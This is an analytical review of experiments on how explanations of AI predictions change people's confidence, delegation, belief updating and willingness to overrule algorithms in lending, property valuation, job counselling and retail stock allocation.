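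The evidence that people delegated more effectively is somewhat stronger here. The two categories imply that people alone would get about 56.5% of the loans right, and the AI's accuracy was a little under 70%. Delegating another 5.6% of the loans at random would therefore have raised joint accuracy by at most about 0.8 percentage points. The actual increase was 2.8 points, so most of it seems to come from better choices about which loans to delegate. However, an increase of that size would arise by chance about once in 24 experiments if explanations had no effect.

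### Loss of confidence and disagreement with the AI

The researchers attribute the fall in confidence to surprise. In their example, a loan officer learns that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, a factor she has never thought important. She becomes less confident in her own decisions about new clients and delegates more of them to the AI.

Her doubt is useful only if the AI is right about new clients. If the model had picked up an accidental pattern in its data, the same surprise would make her delegate cases she could have judged better herself. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but both experiments used models that worked reasonably well. Both also involved people who overestimated themselves, so almost any fall in confidence brought their confidence closer to their actual ability. The same explanation could leave underconfident people worse calibrated.

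The loan experiment provides some evidence for the role of surprise. After seeing the explanations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how similar the AI's approach was to their own. Those who gave a rating of 5 or less lost confidence, more so on the loans that people judge badly. Those who gave higher ratings hardly changed in confidence, apart from a marginal rise on the loans that people judge well.

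However, the researchers did not randomly assign participants to agree or disagree with the AI. Participants reported their own agreement after the explanations could have affected them, so a drop in confidence might have led some to describe the AI's approach as different from their own. The researchers also compared each subgroup of the explanation group with the whole group that got no explanations. People who see an AI as unlike themselves may have been less confident from the start, and this comparison would wrongly attribute that difference to the explanations. The researchers recommend that future experiments vary the degree of agreement directly.

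## Explanations that confirm or contradict prior beliefs

In the loan experiment, the people who lost confidence were those who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. This doesn't show whether they came to agree with the AI. A loan officer can start to doubt her judgment of new clients without accepting that new clients are a bad risk.

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz measured how people's beliefs about a task changed. The AI only advised participants, so the results concern reliance, not delegation. One experiment involved laypeople and the other real estate experts. In both, participants first decided alone, then with or without help from an AI, then alone again. They got no feedback on their decisions along the way.

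### Laypeople deciding whom to trust with money

The researchers recruited 607 people through Prolific to play investors. In each round, an investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. The borrower could then repay, which left the investor with 20 units, or keep everything, which left the investor with nothing. Investing therefore made financial sense whenever the chance of repayment was above 50%.

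The borrowers were real people who had already decided, in an earlier study at a German university, whether they would repay. Investors saw ten of their characteristics, including competitiveness, patience, agreeableness and whether they had older siblings. Bauer and colleagues chose characteristics that people would not have strong beliefs about.

Each investor made 10 decisions alone, 20 with the AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and 10 more alone. The last 10 borrowers were the same as the first 10, though nobody told the investors. During the 20 decisions with the AI, 301 investors also got a local explanation of each prediction, and the other 306 were in the black-box condition. The explanations came from LIME, which, like SHAP, gives each input a contribution to the prediction. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to artificial cases that resemble the real one.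 Investors saw the contributions as green bars for evidence that the borrower would repay and red bars for evidence against.

The researchers inferred beliefs from choices. If people invest less often with competitive borrowers than with otherwise similar ones, they are treating competitiveness as a warning sign. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much weight each group put on each characteristic.

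At first, investors gave by far the most weight to agreeableness. They also favoured patient borrowers and avoided competitive ones. The AI's explanations matched investors' views on patience and competitiveness, which had the largest contributions, but showed almost no contribution from agreeableness. While investors could see them, the explanations raised the weight investors gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%, and reduced the weight they gave to agreeableness by 45%.

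Once the AI was gone, only the changes that fitted investors' original beliefs lasted. The effect of having seen explanations was still 149% for competitiveness and 59% for patience, but investors went back to relying on agreeableness about as much as before. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on the weight investors gave to any of these traits.

A second measure gave similar results. Before and after using the AI, investors picked the three characteristics they most wanted to see for one more borrower. Among those who got explanations, the share who picked competitiveness rose from 56.5% to 74.1%, while demand for agreeableness did not change significantly.

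The researchers see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in favour of existing beliefs. But only one strong belief conflicted with the explanations, and it concerned whether a characteristic mattered at all. Investors may instead have found a long red bar easier to remember than a missing one.

### How explanations made the investors less accurate

Investors who got explanations made worse decisions than those in the black-box condition, both with the AI and afterwards. The figures are shares of decisions that earned the investor the most money:

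| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| With explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The loss while they had the AI came from the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, investors with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for investors without. Those with explanations made the right decision 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for those without. These figures almost exactly match how often each group invested, so nearly all of these borrowers must have repaid, which made nearly every refusal a mistake.

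The investors seem to have counted competitiveness twice. The AI had already taken it into account when it predicted that the borrower would repay, so an investor who overruled the prediction because of the red bar was counting it against the borrower again. Investors could do this without thinking badly of the AI, and on average they guessed that its accuracy was about 71%, with or without explanations.

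But the size of the loss depends on the particular borrowers. About 79% of them repaid, so an investor who trusted everybody would have been right more often than the AI, which was right a little under 70% of the time. Anything that made investors more cautious was therefore likely to lower their accuracy. The experiment also used only 50 borrowers, 19 of them in the most competitive category.

These explanations made people follow the AI less, rather than too readily. They also cost people money by strengthening a belief about competitive borrowers that was barely true. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time, and the others 79.8%.

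### Experts who revised their beliefs about apartments

For the second experiment, the researchers contacted about 6,000 people through the German real estate association IVD, and 153 took part, including estate agents, valuers and property developers. On average, they had worked in the industry for 13.8 years but rated their own experience of valuing apartments at 5.7 out of 10. The researchers did not compare more and less knowledgeable experts, which Bauer and colleagues later did in *Please take over*.

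The experts estimated asking prices per square metre. Every apartment had the same seven features, such as three rooms and a lift. The apartments differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and whether their district's share of Green party voters was below, at or above the city average. Experts earned a point for each estimate within €500 of the real asking price, and the ten with the most points won €100 each.

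This experiment measured beliefs directly. Each expert first saw four apartments and set a slider for each of the three features, from −€2,500 to +€2,500, to show how much that feature added to or took off an average price of €9,600. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then priced eight more apartments, either alone, with an AI's price, or with the AI's price and SHAP values for the three features. Finally, they set the sliders again for the original four apartments.

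The experts moved each slider by these average amounts between the two occasions:

- alone: €166
- with unexplained prices: €165
- with explained prices: €299

Seeing the AI's prices alone therefore made no difference to what experts believed about the features. To find out how far explanations pulled beliefs towards them, the researchers treated each later belief as a weighted average:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

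The expert ignores the explanation if *a* is 1 and adopts it completely if *a* is 0. In the regressions, explanations shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the earlier belief to the SHAP value.

The researchers then separated the explanations that agreed with an expert's earlier belief from those that didn't. They counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the belief, for example if both the expert and the AI thought that a balcony raised the price. About half of the explanations did. Adding up the estimates in *Expl(AI)ned* gives the following weights on the explanation:

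| Earlier belief | Explanation contradicts it | Explanation confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Experts learned from explanations that confirmed their beliefs and also moved towards those that contradicted them, but gave the contradicting ones less weight. This difference in weight was significant across all beliefs and for confident beliefs, but not for less confident ones. Experts gave confirming explanations about the same weight however confident they were, and strongly resisted contradicting ones only when they were confident.

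An expert can give a contradicting explanation less weight and still change her belief more. If she believes that a balcony adds €400 and the explanation says +€600, a weight of 0.47 moves her belief by €94. If the explanation says −€600, a weight of 0.30 moves it by €300, because the explanation is much further from her initial belief. The bias is that she moves a smaller share of the distance towards the explanation when it contradicts her.

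### Whether this has to be a bias

The researchers compare their experts with someone who updates beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. They argue that such a person would not give an explanation more weight for agreeing with what she already believed.

That is true if she knows how reliable the explanation is. If she isn't sure, its agreement with her beliefs is evidence about its reliability. An experienced valuer who sees an AI deduct money for a balcony may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the AI, and the surer she is about balconies, the more confident she should be in that conclusion. The pattern in the table is what we would expect from her. The 2021 working-paper version of *Expl(AI)ned*, which covered only the investment game, reported in its abstract that trust in the AI's accuracy influenced how people revised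 their beliefs, which fits this account.

The experts knew that the AI accounted for over 70% of the variation in prices, so they had some reason to take it seriously. But that figure measures the model's overall performance, and is only weak evidence that the model is right about balconies. An experiment would show that the experts were biased only if they rejected explanations that contradicted their beliefs more often than their own accuracy justified.

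The sign test is also crude because it ignores size. An expert who thinks that a balcony adds €50 and sees an explanation of +€1,000 counts as confirmed, although she has learned that her estimate was far too low. The researchers repeated the analysis with a stricter definition based on the distance between belief and explanation, and report that their main results held.

### Effects on a city the AI knew nothing about

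At the end, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany, without help. The researchers had left Chemnitz out of the AI's training data, and they found that different features matter for prices there.

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown that many Green voters in a district added about €652 to the predicted price per square metre, while few took off about €613. The experts' average estimates for Chemnitz were:

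| | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| After unexplained prices | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| After explained prices | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

Experts who had seen explanations applied the pattern to Chemnitz, and the gap in their prices was more than twice the €1,265 gap in the explanations. But the averages are unreliable. Each expert priced only one Chemnitz apartment and, judging by the numbers in the analysis, 59 experts got explanations, so each average for this group may be based on about 20 people. The effect for districts with many Green voters is significant only at the 10% level. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

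If the effect is real, explanations can influence decisions in which nobody uses an AI. Rules on human oversight would not apply to the Chemnitz valuations, because the experts made them without an AI. They had full control, formally and in practice, but still based their prices partly on a pattern that a model had learned about other cities, which would be considered learning if the pattern were well chosen.

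### Job counsellors who saw risk scores for the unemployed

The online experiments lasted minutes and involved invented decisions, whereas Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied explanations at a public employment agency in an unnamed European country. Its counsellors had to classify each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. The setting closely resembles a Portuguese system that *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes.

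From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres saw a risk assessment for each job seeker from a model trained on 95 features. They could keep it or replace it with their own, then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly chose three of the centres, where counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest for that job seeker. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 79 counsellors in the centres with explanations and 77 in the others.

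The explanations were selective. If the model classified somebody as high-risk, counsellors saw the six features that raised the risk most and none that lowered it. If it classified somebody as low-risk, they saw only features that lowered the risk. For medium-risk cases, they saw three features that raised the risk and three that lowered it.

### Reading contributions as causes

Wan and colleagues argue that such explanations are easy to misread. If an explanation lists being over 56 as a reason for a high-risk assessment, a counsellor might read it as "because she is over 56, she will struggle to find work", although SHAP values describe the model, not causes in the world.

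The ranking can also hide an important feature. When several features contain similar information, SHAP divides the credit between them, so each looks less important than it would alone. If the model includes a person's age and several features that depend on it, such as the length of her career, age may drop out of the top six. SHAP also compares each case with the average case, and a counsellor has no clear idea what that would look like.

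A short list of features doesn't explain why somebody is likely to stay unemployed. According to Wan and colleagues, counsellors fill this gap with their own beliefs. People tend to explain events by a few strong causes. If the list includes a cause that a counsellor already favours, she sees her theory confirmed and becomes more confident, even though the list is no evidence that the theory is true.

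Wan and colleagues give the example of two job applicants with the same predicted performance. The explanation for one cites a PhD, and the explanation for the other cites an online certificate. An employer who values PhDs more will feel surer about the first applicant and hire that person. The explanations can therefore bring the employer's own preference into the hiring decision, even if the predictions are unbiased.

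### When the counsellors' confidence changed

To test this, the researchers estimated counsellors' beliefs from their final assessments rather than asking them. They used a regression to pick out the features most closely associated with the counsellors' choices. It selected seven, including age, previous long-term unemployment and receiving a social integration subsidy. For each case, the researchers counted how many of these seven were among SHAP's top six. They could also do this for the centres without explanations, where the model still had a top six but nobody saw it.

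The regression results imply these average confidence ratings:

| | None of the counsellors' features in the top six | Four or more in the top six |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| With explanations | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −0.25 | +0.03 |

Wan and colleagues emphasise the 0.28-point gap between the two differences and describe it as a relative increase in confidence when explanations match beliefs. But almost all of the gap comes from the left-hand column, where explanations that included none of the features the counsellors cared about lowered their confidence by a quarter of a point. Explanations that matched their beliefs hardly raised it. The drop was confined to cases with no match, and shrank to 0.04 points when the researchers added cases in which one feature matched.

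The one exception involved a separate list of features that tended to prompt counsellors to raise the risk above the model's assessment, such as citizenship of a country outside the EU. When counsellors raised the risk and the explanation contained at least two of these features, they were about 0.18 points more confident than counsellors without explanations. They showed no such gain when they lowered the risk. The gain is closer to the confirmation that Wan and colleagues had in mind, and more worrying, because the counsellors were becoming surer about overruling the model.

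All of these results are less certain than they appear. The researchers randomised six centres but calculated significance as if they had randomised individual cases. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so a test based on how the centres were randomised could at best only just reach the usual 5% threshold. Counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education and experience, but they saw different numbers of people per month. Wan and colleagues reply that differences between centres would not explain why the effect grows with the number of matching features. This argument is reasonable, but it does not make up for the small number of centres.

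Their measure of belief is also weak. It describes counsellors collectively, so it doesn't show whether an explanation matched the beliefs of the person reading it. Counsellors also made the assessments after seeing the model's, so some of the "counsellors' features" may really be the model's. The paper has no data on whether confidence led to worse decisions, and supports that claim only with an argument, illustrated by examples like the one about the PhD.

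### Comparing the findings on belief match

Taken at face value, the studies disagree about whether explanations do more when they confirm beliefs or when they contradict them.

| Study | How researchers measured belief match | What they measured | When explanations had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Please take over*, less knowledgeable estate agents | method not given in the abstract | delegation | when they matched |
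| *Expl(AI)ned*, laypeople | the group's choices before the AI | weight on each characteristic after the AI | when they matched |
| *Expl(AI)ned*, experts | sign of each expert's slider setting | later slider settings | when they matched |
| Wan and colleagues, job counsellors | features the counsellors had in common with the model | confidence in the final assessment | mostly when they didn't match |
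| *Knowing (Not) to Know*, finance and insurance workers | participants' own rating of similarity, after the explanations | confidence in their own predictions | when they didn't match |

The type of explanation is one possible reason. Both experiments in *Expl(AI)ned* used local explanations, whereas the finance and insurance workers got global ones. People given local explanations have to infer the general pattern from many single cases, and can easily remember the cases that fit their beliefs. *Expl(AI)ned* suggests that global explanations might reduce confirmation bias by showing the general pattern directly. For example, a plot of how being a new client affects the AI's predictions across all loans is harder to overlook.

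Another possible reason is the kind of decision people had to make. Someone who gets advice still has to produce her own answer, and she can use the parts of an explanation she agrees with and ignore the rest. But someone deciding whether to delegate has to compare herself with the AI, so any sign that it knows something she doesn't is directly relevant to her choice, whether or not she believes it.

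Neither the type of explanation nor the right to make the final decision fully explains why the groups responded differently. The job counsellors got local explanations and kept the final decision, just like the real estate experts, but their confidence responded mainly to a lack of agreement, as it did among the finance and insurance workers.

The studies' results are more consistent when grouped by what the researchers measured. The two that measured beliefs about the task found that people accept explanations that agree with their beliefs more readily than ones that contradict them. The two that measured confidence found that contradictory explanations lower it, while matching ones have little effect. One person could easily show both patterns. An expert who sees the AI deduct money for a balcony may hardly change her view of balconies but still feel less sure of her next valuation, losing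 confidence in her judgment without improving it.

The remaining study, *Please take over*, measured delegation and found that less knowledgeable agents delegated more after a match than after a mismatch. If a mismatch lowers confidence, and lower confidence leads people to delegate, the opposite should have happened. A mismatch may have made them doubt the AI as well as themselves. In the earlier example, delegating was worth €65 to the agent and deciding alone €70. If a mismatch lowers her estimate of her own success by ten percentage points, deciding alone is worth €60, and she delegates as long as her opinion of the AI stays the same. If her estimate of the AI's success also falls by ten points, delegating is worth €55, and she decides alone. A match that raised her estimate of the AI's success by ten points without changing her self-confidence would make her delegate.

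On this account, people delegate after an explanation contradicts their beliefs if they trust the AI enough to blame themselves for the mismatch. Finance and insurance workers may have blamed themselves, since their confidence fell with explanations but their opinion of the AI didn't improve. Newcomers to the property market may have blamed the AI instead. This is speculation, and we might expect newcomers to be the first to blame themselves.

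Differences in measurement could also explain much of the disagreement between the studies, without a psychological explanation. An explanation can match an expert's beliefs about the direction of each factor's effect and still include none of the factors she considers important. The finance and insurance workers' similarity ratings may also partly reflect their loss of confidence. None of the studies randomly assigned people to explanations that matched their beliefs or didn't.

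### An experiment that could settle it

To randomly assign whether an explanation matches a person's beliefs, researchers would need explanations that differ while the AI's advice stays the same. They could produce such explanations without faking them by training two models. Large apartments usually have more rooms, so one model could rely mainly on floor area and the other on the number of rooms, and both could give nearly the same prices with the same accuracy. Estate agents would first use sliders to report their beliefs about each feature, as in *Expl(AI)ned*. The researchers would then randomly give each agent either the model closer to her beliefs or the one further from them.

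They would also randomise the type of explanation and the arrangement. Half of the agents would get global plots, and half would get local explanations of the example apartments used to draw those plots. Half would see the AI's price and then set their own, and half would decide whether to delegate before seeing any price. Control groups would get the AI without explanations. Before and after the explanations, everyone would report what they believed about each feature, how accurate they expected to be on each apartment, and how accurate they expected the AI to be.

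The accounts predict different results:

| If the findings differ because of | the experiment should show |
|---|---|
| the type of explanation | contradictions change beliefs more with global plots than with local explanations, in both arrangements |
| advice or delegation | mismatches lower confidence mainly among agents who can delegate |
| what researchers measured | in every group, matches do more to change beliefs and mismatches do more to lower confidence |
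| whom people blame | after a mismatch, agents delegate more only if their opinion of the AI holds up |

A test of market knowledge at the start would show whether newcomers and experts blame different parties. The researchers could also add a third, less accurate model that matched the agents' mistaken beliefs. If explanations made agents delegate to this model or follow it more, and they did worse as a result, that would be overreliance caused by the match with their beliefs, which none of these studies has shown.

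The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting one effect of the same size, which here would mean at least 600 professionals. Bauer and colleagues wrote to about 6,000 professionals to recruit 153.

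## Explanations that led people to overrule the algorithm

The investors in *Expl(AI)ned* overruled the AI when its explanations strengthened a belief they already held about competitive borrowers. Employees at a fashion company and online participants acting as loan officers also followed an algorithm less when they could see how it worked. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that explanations make people defer to AI.

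A loan officer may overrule a model because she thinks she has found a fault in its logic, because she accepts its predictions but objects that it treats people unfairly, or because she knows something about the applicant that isn't in its data. An explanation can give her any of these reasons, and whether overruling the model improves the decision depends on which one she has.

### Stock allocators and two algorithms

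Allocators at Tapestry, the company behind Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A poor allocation can lose sales at one shop while leaving another with stock that might have sold elsewhere. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there with two algorithms that recommended quantities, reported in the MIT Sloan working paper *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*.

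For half of the decisions, allocators got a recommendation from an algorithm they could understand, a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For the other half, they got one from a machine-learning model that was much harder to interpret. The model used 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, published by MIT Sloan. The allocators made the final decision in both cases, so the experiment is about reliance, not delegation.

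When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't interpret, and they performed better with it. Brown reports that when they overruled the simple algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. Neither her article nor the working paper's abstract gives acceptance rates or the size of the losses.

The two algorithms performed about equally well, so the losses most likely came from how the allocators changed the recommendations. Some changes may have prevented a shortage, but overall the allocators gained less, or lost more, by changing the simple algorithm's recommendations than by changing the other model's.

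### Why the allocators overruled the one they understood

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the people who had developed the algorithms. They concluded that allocators were prone to "overconfident troubleshooting", which means rejecting a recommendation because they overestimated how well they understood complex processes. When a recommendation surprised them, allocators looked for the reason behind it and often made up a story that linked the algorithm's inputs to its output. They could do this only with the simple algorithm.

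An invented example shows how easy it is to find such a story. Suppose that a shop sold 4 handbags three weeks ago, 8 the week after and 12 last week, and that the algorithm gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends:

0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 9.2 handbags

One allocator sees that sales are rising and sends 16. Another remembers that a coach party visited last week, treats the 12 as a fluke and sends 6. Both understand the formula perfectly, but neither can learn from it how many customers will want a handbag next week, and at least one of them is wrong about that number.

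The allocators also had reason to trust the machine-learning model because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing" the algorithm. People who are unsure what to do often follow others with similar knowledge and experience. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with a model that allocators could not question.

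### How much of this was due to the explanation

This combination makes it hard to say what the experiment shows about explanations. The two groups of decisions involved algorithms that differed in their data and complexity as well as in how easy they were to understand, so the experiment had no true black-box condition. Allocators might have accepted the simple algorithm more often too if colleagues had helped to build it. A cleaner experiment would give all allocators the machine-learning model, tell them all who had worked on it, and show an explanation to only half of them.

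Allocators also had a sound reason to doubt the simple algorithm. Those who knew that it used only three weeks of sales could tell that it didn't account for upcoming holidays or promotions, so an allocator who sent extra stock before a holiday was not necessarily overconfident. The poor results suggest that many changes were less sensible than that, but the researchers blamed overconfidence largely on the basis of interviews with a small group of employees at one company.

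The result seems to contradict the experiment in which explanations made estate agents less confident and led them to delegate more. What the explanations revealed may account for the difference. The estate agents saw plots of eight characteristics, with patterns that many of them may not have expected. The allocators saw a formula that used only the last three weeks of sales, which they could look up themselves. People may doubt themselves when they discover that a model is more sophisticated than their own method, but doubt the model when they discover that it is cruder. No experiment has tested this directly.

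### When finding a fault helps

Overruling an algorithm improves results if the person does better than the algorithm on the cases she overrules, even if she does worse overall. Suppose the algorithm would decide 85 of 100 cases correctly and the person alone would decide 70 correctly. If she overrules it in ten cases and gets six of them right, where the algorithm would have gotten four, the number of correct decisions rises from 85 to 87.

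If her reason is an apparent fault in the algorithm's logic, the fault has to be real and matter in the case she is deciding. Ignoring holidays is a real fault in a sales forecast, but it does no harm in a week without a holiday. Her correction must also be better than the original recommendation. In the handbag example, suppose customers want 11 bags. The allocator who spotted the rising trend was right that 9 was too few, but by sending 16 she turned a shortage of 2 into a surplus of 5.

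Seeing how a model works doesn't reliably help people find its real faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* found experimentally that greater transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with (abstract on the website of We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre). People may therefore reject good recommendations because of imagined faults and still miss serious errors.

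People can make much worse decisions when they reject good recommendations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical credit officer who remains fully in control of her decisions but ignores the predictions of a model she distrusts, although they would substantially improve lending.

People like her may benefit from a different kind of explanation, one that shows the results of their own decisions rather than how the tool works. Researchers studied how managers at the fashion retailer Zara used a pricing tool over seven sales campaigns. During that time, Zara revised its dashboards to make it easier for managers to see how much revenue their decisions had brought in. Those who had overruled the tool most often then followed it more, the business school IESE reports. A dashboard can show an allocator that her last 20 changes lost sales, which she can't learn from even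 a perfect explanation of the algorithm's formula.

Most of the managers at Zara were more likely to depart from the tool's prices when they had too many recommendations to check. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, by contrast, overloaded superiors approve what their subordinates propose. Lack of time can evidently lead people to fall back on their own habits instead of following the algorithm's advice.

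### Loan decisions and unfair penalties

An allocator who overrules a sales forecast thinks the forecast is wrong. People can also overrule a prediction they believe if they object to how the model made it. Chan (2026) studied this using real $10,000 loans from a private American lender in *Preference for Explainable AI*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of loan requests from unemployed people who needed money to live on. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of defaulting below 10% and the other's above 90% (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk loan, or override it and approve both. They knew that the lender would act on their response if it was randomly selected.

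The participants played loan officers, but nothing shows that they had ever worked as one. The study's public registration, Chan (2025), *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, lists inclusion criteria about attention, understanding of the task and not being a bot, but none about lending experience. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on how domain expertise affects overruling. Professional lenders might respond less, because they are used to refusing risky borrowers, or more, because they know discrimination law.

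The registration describes three versions of the explanation. The first was a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk. The second added SHAP values for the high-risk borrower's finances, and the third also included SHAP values for race and gender. Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised borrowers for being non-White or female. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper in an online library of research on sustainable finance, puts the increase at 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. These figures imply that the share of participants who overrode the AI rose from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters still followed its recommendation.

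Chan also asked participants to estimate how the loans would turn out and rewarded good estimates. According to Altiorem, the effect on overriding stayed the same after he took these estimates into account. A moral objection therefore seems to explain the overriding better than a belief that the AI was inaccurate.

### When an objection to unfairness improves the decision

Whether this kind of overruling improves a decision depends partly on whether the model's penalty reflects a real difference in repayment. If non-White borrowers repay more often than the model predicts, because the data reflect past lenders' bad treatment of them, correcting the penalty makes lending fairer and more accurate. If the prediction is accurate, overruling it costs the lender money but may still be right, since accuracy doesn't make it acceptable to refuse someone a loan because of their race. *Beware of "Explanations"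 of AI* notes that many countries prohibit lenders from using gender in credit risk models.

The override was expensive in Chan's experiment. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, an article about an earlier version of the paper, describes the loans as interest-free. If the AI's predictions were correct and borrowers who defaulted repaid nothing, each additional loan to a high-risk borrower would cost the lender over $9,000 on average. Participants who received a fixed payment bore none of this loss.

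Approving the loan was also a crude way of correcting an unfair penalty. Suppose the AI predicts a 92% chance that a Black woman will default, and her race and gender account for 10 percentage points of this. Without them, her predicted risk would still be about 82%, and a White man with the same finances would probably be refused too. The penalty is unfair, but it does not decide the outcome, as it would if her predicted risk were 55% and the lender's limit were 50%.

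A list of contributions would not be enough to tell a loan officer which of these situations she was in, because SHAP compares a borrower with the average case, not with an otherwise identical White man. A better test would be to rerun the model with only the race and gender changed and see whether its recommendation changes. Even this would miss unfairness that enters indirectly, for example through a postcode closely linked to race. Chan's explanations named race and gender, which makes unfairness much easier to recognise than it would often be in practice.

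Companies also have reasons to be less open. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that an explanation could leave out gender when a model disadvantages women, or blame a loan refusal on insufficient income when income had no effect on the decision. A loan officer who read such an explanation would have no reason to object, and might feel more comfortable with the decision than she would with no explanation.

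### Choosing not to see the explanation

Explanations can't change the decisions of people who don't look at them, and many of Chan's participants chose not to look. When given the choice, about 80% of participants viewed the AI's prediction, but only about 45% viewed an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

Some participants got a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem reports that those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to avoid the explanation. These figures imply that about 54% of them avoided it, compared with about 45% of those with a fixed bonus.

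Saving time can't easily explain the gap between the groups, because skipping an explanation saves both the same amount of time. The gap depended on what participants expected to find out. It was about 10 points in a version that drew attention to the possible role of race and gender. It faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial, and it also nearly disappeared when he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their phone number was odd or even.

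Chan says this behaviour is consistent with wilful ignorance. A participant who follows the AI without knowing how it works can earn her bonus and tell herself that she only followed a prediction. Once she knows that the AI penalises women, she must choose between the money and her conscience. The results fit this account well, since Chan randomly assigned both the bonuses and the descriptions of the borrowers. But many people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, so wilful ignorance only partly explains why people don't read explanations. Others may not have been interested.

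Other people disapproved of this ignorance. Participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. According to Altiorem, they took away 13.3% of the earnings of people who had followed biased recommendations when their bonus depended on repayment, and penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a role. Loan officers could avoid explanations privately in the experiment, but they might look at them more often if they expected colleagues or customers to judge them like this.

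This limits what we can conclude from experiments that give everyone in one group an explanation. Suppose seeing an unfair penalty makes people 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the algorithm, but only 45% of people look. If those who look respond as everyone else would, the override rate for the whole group rises by only 3.3 points. The true figure could be lower, because people who suspect that an explanation would change their decision may be the most eager to avoid it. Likewise, explanations that increase delegation in an experiment might increase it less in an office where people have to click a button to see them.

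A law requiring companies to make explanations available would not solve this problem if employees could ignore them. Altiorem suggests that rules such as the EU AI Act might help by making it harder for people to remain ignorant, and also mentions giving auditors access. One advantage of auditors is that their pay doesn't depend on whether a particular loan is repaid. They can also look at thousands of decisions together, whereas a loan officer who overrides the AI corrects one case and leaves the model unchanged.

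### Knowing something the model doesn't

The usual argument for letting employees overrule an algorithm is that they may have information it lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, a study at a car parts retailer, gives this as the reason most firms still let managers override data-driven tools. The estate agent who had noticed a damp wall that wasn't in the data had such information.

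But extra information is a good reason to overrule a prediction only if the AI would have predicted something different with that information, and a person often needs an explanation to find that out. Chan's second experiment tested whether people understand this. Participants guessed whether a real borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, and they could buy an explanation that named the main feature behind the label. The task involved no conflict between fairness and money.

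Chan used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism to measure how much the explanation was worth to participants. Each participant states the highest price she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the explanation at the drawn price. Otherwise, she doesn't get it. She has no reason to lie, because she may pay more than the explanation is worth to her if she states too high a price, or miss one she would have been glad to buy if she states too low a price.

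In an experiment registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants considered a borrower who had not worked for two years. After stating a price, they got a private note saying that the borrower had spent this time on an accredited training course and had not been dismissed. They then stated a price again. The registration explains that the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job.

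The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that borrowers labelled high-risk default 80% of the time, and that the employment gap is the main reason for half of these labels. Without the note, a participant should always guess that the borrower defaulted, whatever reason the explanation gives. With the note, the best guess depends on the main reason. If it is the employment gap, the label is probably misleading, and the chance of default is, say, only 30%. If it is something else, the chance remains 80%.

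| | Chance of guessing correctly without the explanation | Chance with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the private note | 80% | 80% |
| With the private note | 55% | 75% |

The participant's chance of being right is low in the bottom left-hand cell because she knows that the label may be misleading but can't tell whether it is. With the explanation she can tell, and her chance of being right rises by 20 percentage points. Before she had the note, the explanation was of no use to her except to satisfy her curiosity.

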